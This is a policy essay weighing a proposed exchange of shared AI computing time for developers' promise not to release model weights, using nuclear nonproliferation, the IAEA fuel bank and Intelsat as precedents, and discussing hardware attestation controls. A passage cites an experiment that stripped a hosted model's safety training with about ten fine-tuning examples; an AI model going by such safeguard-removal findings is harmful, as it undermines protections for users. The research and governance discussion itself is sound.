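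Both results could partly reflect reverse causation, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. Miller tries to reduce this problem by testing whether having a reactor in one year predicts a new weapons programme in the next. He also looks at actual power reactors instead of agreements, because more than 20 countries signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor. His data have one observation per country per year from 1954 to 2000. The numbers of programmes below are calculated from the probabilities he reports.

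| | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

In the last two rows, countries with a reactor finished or under construction started weapons programmes at two and a half times the rate of the rest. This seems to support Fuhrmann, but the difference rests on four cases, including Iran, which had stopped work on its reactor when it began its weapons programme. Richer and more industrial countries are also more likely to build both reactors and bombs. Once Miller accounts for industry and income, a nuclear energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40%, which is not statistically significant, while industrial capacity multiplies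 the odds by about seven.

With only 15 programmes to study, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. The individual histories are more persuasive. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 that pursued weapons after 1954, only five had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina had a power reactor running. Four of the nine with an energy programme acquired weapons, a similar rate to the three of eight without one. Counting North Korea, a borderline case, as having an energy programme would widen the gap to 50% against about 29%.

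Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different kinds of help. Training a country's scientists gives it knowledge that the supplier cannot take back, while a power reactor leaves it dependent on foreign fuel, parts and engineers. A shared computing facility would do some of both. Developers would depend on it because they would need more computing time for every new model, but its operators could not take back a model that a developer had trained there and taken home.

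### Why suppliers had leverage

Miller attributes the weak link between reactors and bombs to two political effects. An energy programme attracts attention because it involves foreign contractors, visible buildings and inspectors. It also gives a country more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type. Firms from five countries built most of the reactors.

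In the 1970s the United States used its influence to block or restrict proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Of the five, only Pakistan went on to build a bomb. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes most of the exporting countries, adopted the same rule in 1992.

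That rule is the closest historical precedent for a promise covering every model a developer trains, wherever it trains it. Suppliers can demand such terms, but they took 14 years to agree on them after the first supplier adopted them. In the meantime, a customer who disliked the American terms could look for a less demanding seller. A developer might likewise turn to commercial cloud companies, which don't ask for a promise about weights.

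The leverage also worked only on countries that took part. Israel, which had no nuclear energy programme, built a reactor and a reprocessing plant in secret with French help. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enrichment and hid the work. American analysts partly missed it because they expected Iraq to need a large reactor from abroad. Miller concludes that a government set on a bomb is probably better off avoiding a public energy programme. For the same reason, a developer with enough chips of its own would do better to train its models on them than at a shared facility that could punish it.

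### Did the promise itself restrain anyone?

Other studies have tested whether joining the NPT made countries less likely to seek nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports a comparison of 13 of them. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Countries choose whether to join the treaty, so comparing members with non-members may mislead. CSIS describes three types of member. The first never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by signing. The second wanted them but joined under pressure from allies or to get the technology, and then found the way to a bomb blocked. The third joined under one government and regretted it under the next, when leaving would have alarmed other countries. The treaty restrains only the second and third types, but the data don't distinguish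 them from the first.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that looked equally likely to join. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, nearly a sixfold difference. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but not a final one, because the model can't measure interest in weapons that governments hide. Hidden differences between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

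Fuhrmann found that nuclear aid made weapons programmes more likely and, with Lupu, that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made them less likely. These findings can both be true if the promise not to build weapons discourages such programmes while the aid offered in return encourages them. In that case, an exchange that relied on the benefit alone, with no inspections or penalties to enforce the promise, would be less likely to work.

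Inspections sometimes failed. In 1991, after the Gulf War, coalition forces found that Iraq, an NPT member, had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Until then the IAEA had mainly checked that countries were not misusing their declared sites, and afterwards it also looked for undeclared ones. In 1997 it approved a stronger inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, which 133 countries have since concluded. Even so, the IAEA largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

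CSIS still concludes that the treaty probably helped, since other governments used information from inspectors to impose sanctions. It adds that companies that run nuclear power plants want to keep their foreign suppliers, so they have a reason to press their own government to comply. A country whose universities and start-ups relied on a shared computing facility might face similar pressure to stop one company from publishing a dangerous model.

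### A fuel reserve that nobody has needed

The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs. The IAEA's fuel bank was meant to remove one reason for countries to build them. Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, says the bank's purpose is to support civilian nuclear power while deterring countries from pursuing enrichment. President Obama had called for such a bank in 2009, describing access to nuclear power as the right of every nation that renounces nuclear weapons.

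The reserve holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metals plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA completed the stock in December 2019, nine years after its board authorised the project. The uranium would fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or reload it three times, enough to power a large city for three years.

The bank has cost donors $150 million, enough to run it for an estimated 20 years, according to The Times of Central Asia. The donors include the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan. The first $50 million came from the investor Warren Buffett through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. He required others to contribute twice as much within two years, and the IAEA's board to approve the plan. NTI credits the deadline with pressing governments that might otherwise have praised the idea without paying for it.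 Founders of a computing facility could also seek a conditional gift with a deadline, since EuroHPC has had to extend its tender while governments found their share of the money.

A country can draw on the reserve only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or in any other way. It must also have a safeguards agreement in force, but it does not have to give up enrichment. Russia's similar reserve at Angarsk, which the IAEA approved earlier, also leaves national fuel programmes unrestricted, according to NS Energy.

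No country is known to have drawn on the IAEA's uranium bank. The bank can still be useful as insurance, but there is little sign that it persuaded any government to abandon enrichment. Iran's programme is older than the bank, and after the 2015 nuclear deal NS Energy reported a suggestion that Iran might supply the bank with some of its own uranium. More recently, negotiators have still been arguing over Iran's stockpile, and RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reports that Kazakhstan has come up as a possible custodian.

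The bank had little to offer such governments. The commercial fuel market normally works, so a guarantee against its failure is worth little. One reactor's worth of fuel would not last long in a country with several reactors. As Miller notes, enrichment is hard to justify economically for a small nuclear energy programme, so a country that insists on it probably wants something that a fuel reserve under international control can't provide, such as national prestige, independence from foreign suppliers or the option of building a bomb.

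Some countries did give up making nuclear fuel, but in direct deals with the United States. Cleary reports in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that the United Arab Emirates agreed to this in 2009, and Taiwan later, in return for civilian nuclear cooperation. Supporters called these terms the "Gold Standard", but a senior State Department official publicly distanced herself from the phrase because it implied that other U.S. nuclear agreements were inadequate. The Emirates also donated to the fuel bank, which suggests that the countries most willing to support a shared reserve were least interested in making fuel themselves.

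A computing offer could cost much more than the fuel bank. Stored uranium stays usable for decades, so one purchase reassures every member. Unused chip time is lost, and granting 10,000 H100s for one year would cost more than the bank's budget for 20 years. A guarantee of hosted access for countries that lose their AI supplier would be more like the fuel bank, because the operator would need to provide access only in an emergency.

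### Intelsat

Intelsat, which has already served as a model for an international AGI project, is the only one of these precedents in which countries jointly owned and ran the technology. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but chose a joint one partly for a quick win in the space race and partly to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that would serve mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global system with other nations. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements.

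Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for the service they used. They received a return on their investment and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Their companies could also win contracts in proportion to the country's investment if their price and quality were competitive. In exchange, members accepted American management and a single global system that ruled out separate ones.

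Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decisions, it also needed votes worth 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

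Intelsat's system of voting by use would not suit this kind of shared computing facility. Intelsat's heaviest users also paid the most, so it was fair to give them the most votes. The computing facility's heaviest users might be developers who contribute only a promise not to release model weights, and voting by use would let them help decide whether they had broken that promise.

Europe had considered threatening to build a rival system in the early 1960s but realised that it lacked the technology, so it gave up little by signing a ban on separate systems. It also won a promise that members would renegotiate later, when everyone expected Europe's position to be stronger. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, gave other members more freedom.

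| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate systems | Disallowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

The United States had wanted to keep the ban but lost. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional ones such as Europe's EUTELSAT and the Arab countries' ArabSat followed in the 1980s. The Soviet Union, which had not joined Intelsat, launched its own Intersputnik system in 1971, but it remained small. Fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone business in the 1990s. By then the Cold War was over and the United States had less reason to support Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

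Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Forethought reasonably treats this as proof that countries can build a strategically important technology together, but it is weaker evidence that they will refrain from building their own. Members didn't build rival systems while they lacked the ability, and began to do so once they could. The AI developers that matter to the exchange can already compete, since they publish models that come close to the frontier.

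Intelsat's quick start may still be worth copying. Its founders went from the American law to a signed agreement in two years because they negotiated in a small group and left the hardest questions for later. A computing facility could also start with interim terms, perhaps a two-year promise covering only a developer's strongest model. But a small group of friendly governments would be a poor start if it excluded the countries whose developers publish the most capable weights.

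### What a breach would release

Nuclear suppliers can punish a breach by withholding new fuel, without which a reactor eventually stops. A published AI model, however, keeps working without its developer or any other central provider, as Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

Another difference is that a country that decides to break the nuclear bargain still has to produce the material and build a weapon, which usually takes years. North Korea took three years from leaving the treaty to its first test, even though it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs by 1992. Governments can use that time to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack, but they would have no such time if a country published weights, which takes hours.

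The most important difference from the NPT is that a single holdout could defeat an agreement on weights, because anyone can copy weights once they are released. Four countries outside the NPT have nuclear weapons today, and many scholars still consider the treaty a success, because North Korea's bomb does not give one to Libya. An agreement on weights with the same record would have failed.

Keeping a developer's strongest models on the facility's machines would recreate some of the dependence that gave nuclear suppliers leverage. But countries accepted dependence on foreign fuel because few could make it more cheaply at home, while large AI companies already own or rent the chips they need.

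AI also differs from nuclear technology and satellites in who controls it. States ran or closely supervised most of the nuclear programmes covered by the NPT. Forethought notes that the American government had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every American launcher, so no private company could build a network without its help. Today private companies own nearly all AI chips and lead AI development, and a treaty could bind them only through their governments. Most governments have only a few years' experience of regulating AI, whereas they had managed telecommunications for half a century or more before Intelsat.

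As with COMSAT, a government could bring companies in by creating or appointing one to sign on the country's behalf. This worked for satellites because one company could represent the whole American effort. For AI, the United States and China would each have to choose among several rival laboratories. Any laboratory left out would be free to publish its weights unless its government also passed a law against it.

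## What harm could the exchange do if it worked?

If the main open-weight developers all signed and kept their promises, new models above the threshold would exist only on their developers' machines, at the facility, or with a limited number of licensed holders. That would achieve the aim of the exchange, but it could also harm people, starting with those who took no part in it.

### What outside users would lose

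Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for these users in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Most countries cannot train or host a frontier model, so downloading weights is one of the few ways they can get AI that they control. If others cut off access to weights and offer nothing in their place, he expects people to move to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators see less of what they do.

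His evidence for this displacement is indirect. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% suspected or knew that staff used public AI tools their employers had banned. Both cases show people getting around restrictions, but neither involved model weights.

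Better evidence exists on how unevenly computing is spread across countries. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted the "cloud regions" (clusters of linked data centres) of six large providers in October 2023. Only 39 countries had a cloud region, and only 30 had one with AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 regions with such chips. South Africa was the only African country with any, and its chips were a model from 2017. The same team later found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

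OECD's *The geography of AI compute* says the method's main limitation is that it counts regions but not the chips in them. The first count also left out Google's own chips, private clusters and public supercomputers. The method shows where the machines are, not who can rent them. A company in Ghana can use chips in Amsterdam, but Ghana's government has no authority over those machines. Computing time at a shared facility abroad would not give the government authority over the machines there either.

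| What open weights give | What a share of computing time gives | What could narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on one's own machines, even offline | Remote machines that need a connection | Licensed copies in more countries; little for offline use |
| Freedom to adapt the model | Chips, but no model to start from | Adapting the facility's own models on its machines |
| Privacy, because data stay at home | Data on machines that someone else runs | Confidential computing and legal protection |
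| No dependence on a provider | Dependence on the operator and its host government | A legal right to service, and a second site |
| Testing by anyone | Testing by approved users | Guaranteed access for independent researchers |

Of the things users would lose without downloadable weights, the ability to adapt a model is probably the easiest to replace, but the host would need to supervise it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, using as few as ten training examples and less than $0.20. He concludes that restricting downloads doesn't address the real weakness. But a host can inspect the examples a customer uploads, test the adapted model and switch it off, and nobody can do that with a copy someone else has downloaded. The experiment therefore supports checking hosted adaptation more than it supports open release.

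Independence would be the hardest benefit of open weights to replace. Hosted access keeps getting cheaper (the price of using a model that performs as well as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years), but a provider can still withdraw it. In a United Nations transcript, a speaker setting out France's approach warns that someone can switch AI systems off within an hour, and that people who only have access to them are taking an "immense risk". Buying a national version from a large company may not help much. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others often change the form of a customer's dependence without removing it.

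Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* suggests a partial answer, which is for countries to control enough pooled computing to make their dependence reversible. If a provider cut them off, they could move to their own machines. They would still need a model to run there, and the exchange would limit them to older models or ones below the threshold.

How much outsiders lose therefore depends on the threshold. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 fills the memory of nearly 40 H100s, so a ministry with ordinary servers could not run it anyway. It would use a small model, which developers could still publish if it fell below the threshold. Universities, banks and hosting companies that have enough chips to run a large model but cannot train one would lose the most.

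Computing time would not compensate any of these users, because it goes to the developers who stop releasing weights. Gomes considers a middle case, in which restriction comes with "governed alternatives" such as monitored cloud services with subsidised access. He expects this to keep more activity where auditors can see it, though people set on evading oversight would still go elsewhere. The exchange would match this case only if its members also paid for outsiders to use hosted models.

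*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) has similar aims, combining technology transfer and a share of the economic gains with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Past promises of this kind have often been broken. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that poorer countries have given foreign researchers access to genetic resources under international agreements and have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. Members could reduce the risk of another broken promise by starting the hosted service before the open releases stop.

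### Fewer people in control

A developer that publishes its weights gives up the power to raise the price, change the model or refuse a customer. Under the exchange, developers would keep that power over their strongest models, and the facility's members would gain the power to decide which models cannot be published.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines a more extreme case, in which Western AGI development merges into one project. It finds the overall effect very unclear but tentatively guesses that merging would be bad, because it would concentrate power and give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that, if progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happened next for everyone. That project might choose to give some power back, for example by open-sourcing its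 models, but a developer in the exchange would have promised not to release its weights.

The best reply to the concern about centralization is that developers who sign would remain separate competitors. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the dangers of a single dominant project, accepts that having several projects would remove much of the concern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep their frontier weights private, so the exchange would extend an existing concentration.

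The exchange would reduce competition among hosts. Any cloud company can sell access to a model whose weights are public, which holds the price down and gives customers alternatives. Licensing several hosts would preserve some of this competition, as long as the licences went to more than the biggest companies. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, American companies run 87 AI data-centre hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. If the facility chose hosts by their present capacity, American and Chinese companies would run about 95% of the hubs.

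Another problem is that a government whose companies sell hosted access would gain from a low threshold, which would remove those companies' free competitors. Members could guard against this by requiring the consent of countries without a frontier developer for any change to the threshold, and by letting the threshold lapse unless members renew it. Making the facility a treaty organisation would help less. Chatham House notes that CERN's status, with its legal immunities and direct government funding, insulates it from political pressure, but the same immunities could stop a developer or user from challenging the facility's decisions in a national court.

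### Faster development and more to steal

Giving chips to AI developers helps them build stronger models. If Cunningham's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K3 is right, 10,000 H100s could complete a final training run about 1.6 times as large in a year. That would bring an open-weight developer somewhat closer to the leaders without advancing the frontier.

The effect worldwide would be small, because the gigafactories' first phase will probably hold well under 1% of all AI computing by the time it opens. When chips are scarce, the facility would also use chips that another developer would otherwise have bought. The objection is much stronger against the largest joint laboratories, such as Belfield's partnership with tens of millions of H100-equivalents. *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, another posting of the Forethought paper, leaves open whether pooling that much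 computing would speed up the United States overall and how much China would accelerate in response.

Theft is a more serious risk whatever the size of the facilities, because the same defences could protect several developers' unreleased models. Forethought points out that a single project has fewer systems to protect but not necessarily fewer components, and that it might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

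Whether the theft of a model leaves the world worse off than having no exchange depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If it would have published the model, the thief gets something everyone would have had, though the theft still does some harm because defenders may not know that an attacker has the model and cannot study a copy themselves. If the developer could not have trained the model without the grant, the facility has created a new danger. Members could limit this danger by reserving some grants for running models or for safety work, though developers want training time most. They could also spread recipients across separate sites, but this would lose some of the benefit of a large cluster.

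### Does a "CERN for AI" distract from binding limits?

Some campaigners for stronger rules on AI argue that governments should not build a "CERN for AI". They want states to agree on red lines, meaning things that no AI developer may do, and then create an inspection body like the IAEA. They think a joint laboratory would realistically try to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little for safety, while using up money and political attention. A project that merged those companies and paused their race might help, but they don't expect it to happen.

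The argument's first premise is that AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, which leaves no time for slow projects. The second is that the world mainly lacks enforcement and political will, which more research will not supply.

If the danger is that close, it is a reason not to wait for gigafactories that may open in late 2028, or for a treaty. António Guterres has asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), but Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, judge binding coordination on many aspects of AI close to impossible at present. Members of the exchange could rent chips and sign contracts with a few companies much sooner than most states could ratify a treaty, so the closeness of the danger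 is a weak reason to reject the exchange.

Recent politics gives the other premise more support. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the trend in its title. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) calls proposals for a treaty on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

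There are some signs of the political will that *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* argues AI safety desperately needs. It reports that France got the UN Security Council to take up the danger of losing control over AI as a security issue for the first time.

But enforcement also needs some research. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Harack and colleagues estimate that dependable checks on data-centre computing are about five years away. Some of the research could be done at a facility where developers accept testing.

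Even if political will is what's mainly lacking, the exchange differs from a research laboratory because it is meant to give unwilling developers a reason to accept a limit. It would also require less of China than a broad inspection regime. Testers can examine a model through a hosted service, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3, and registering a model's fingerprint doesn't reveal its weights.

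Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks an inspection body could know where the largest data centres are and inspect them, but that this would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, similarly urges governments to consider the limitations of the IAEA model. Inspecting data centres would not stop anyone from uploading a finished AI model, so the red lines would also need a rule on release.

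Nuclear history also doesn't support putting the treaty first. The IAEA was founded in 1957, when its main attraction was help with civilian technology, and states concluded the NPT 11 years later. Wilkinson and colleagues find that rules made after a crisis work best when institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. They recommend drafting agreements with agreed red lines in advance, so that governments can adopt them quickly when a crisis comes. A facility with working contracts and experienced testers could be useful preparation.

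Some advocates want both a laboratory and stronger global rules. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a joint laboratory that trains frontier models and an agency that supervises how it shares them. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that Europe create a CERN for AI and promote the EU's code of practice for AI companies as a global safety baseline. The two ideas are compatible on paper, but governments with limited budgets and few AI specialists might not pursue both.

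The exchange could also make it harder to pass a law against releasing weights. A company that receives $258 million of computing for withholding its weights has a good reason to oppose a law that would make it withhold them for free. Members could remove that reason by guaranteeing each grant for its full term, even if a government bans releases before the term ends. They would find it harder to stop governments from citing the exchange as proof that no law is needed.

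### Controls in the chips

Gomes would keep weights open and put the controls in the hardware that runs them. The method is attestation, which here means that a chip produces a signed statement about its own activity that others can check.

Each chip would carry a sealed security module with its own secret key. During training, the module would count the chip's operations and sign a record of the count. A verifier would check the signatures and combine records from thousands of chips. It could then confirm, for example, that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing, without seeing the weights or the training data. A design called FlexHEG adds a processor that enforces rules as well as reporting on them. The chip's owner or a group of states could set those rules and update them later.

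Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would record every training run larger than a threshold set well below the frontier. Models at about the current frontier would run only on approved installations that protect them from being copied. Chips would also report regularly to an oversight body, which would restrict the capabilities of any chip that failed to report.

Gomes's alternative is less open than it first appears, because frontier models could run only on approved installations that prevent copying. People couldn't download the strongest models and use them as they like, which is close to the exchange's system of licensed holders. His rule on recording training has a weakness that he also identifies in European law. Removing a model's safeguards takes a few dozen examples and a few minutes, far too little computing to reach the threshold.

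Older hardware is a larger problem, because existing chips have no such module and will keep working for years. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, which tolerated old products while new ones met stricter standards. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, today's chips would make up about 6% of it after three years. But ozone damage depended on total emissions, so each replaced product helped, whereas an attacker with a dangerous open model needs only a few dozen unregulated chips, and millions would remain. Small models also run on ordinary computers that the scheme would never cover.

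The technology does not yet work at the necessary scale. Gomes reports that most confidential computing still relies on general-purpose processors, while AI chips run models about 12 times faster on average in one comparison. He calls verifying the total computing used in training at scale an open research problem. Nvidia and the few other companies that design and make most advanced chips would also have to cooperate. He doesn't discuss Huawei, whose chips DeepSeek uses, and a scheme without China would miss some of the most important developers.

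Governments could also use chips that can be controlled remotely to monitor legitimate research, cut off political opponents or protect favoured companies. Even allied countries might refuse chips that a foreign government could switch off. Gomes would require several parties to sign any order to restrict chips, as with the codes that protect nuclear weapons. He would also have independent auditors check a permanent log of every intervention, give civil society groups formal seats in the oversight body, and make each rule expire unless governments renewed it. These safeguards would work poorly in a country whose courts and auditors are not independent.

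*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends pilot studies before any large-scale use of such controls, and compares them to the Joint Verification Experiment, which demonstrated that seismographs could detect nuclear tests. A shared facility could run the first pilot on its own new chips, with users who had already agreed to oversight. If the pilot worked, members could let licensed holders in more countries run strong models on the same kind of chip, which would restore some of the local control that outside users had lost.
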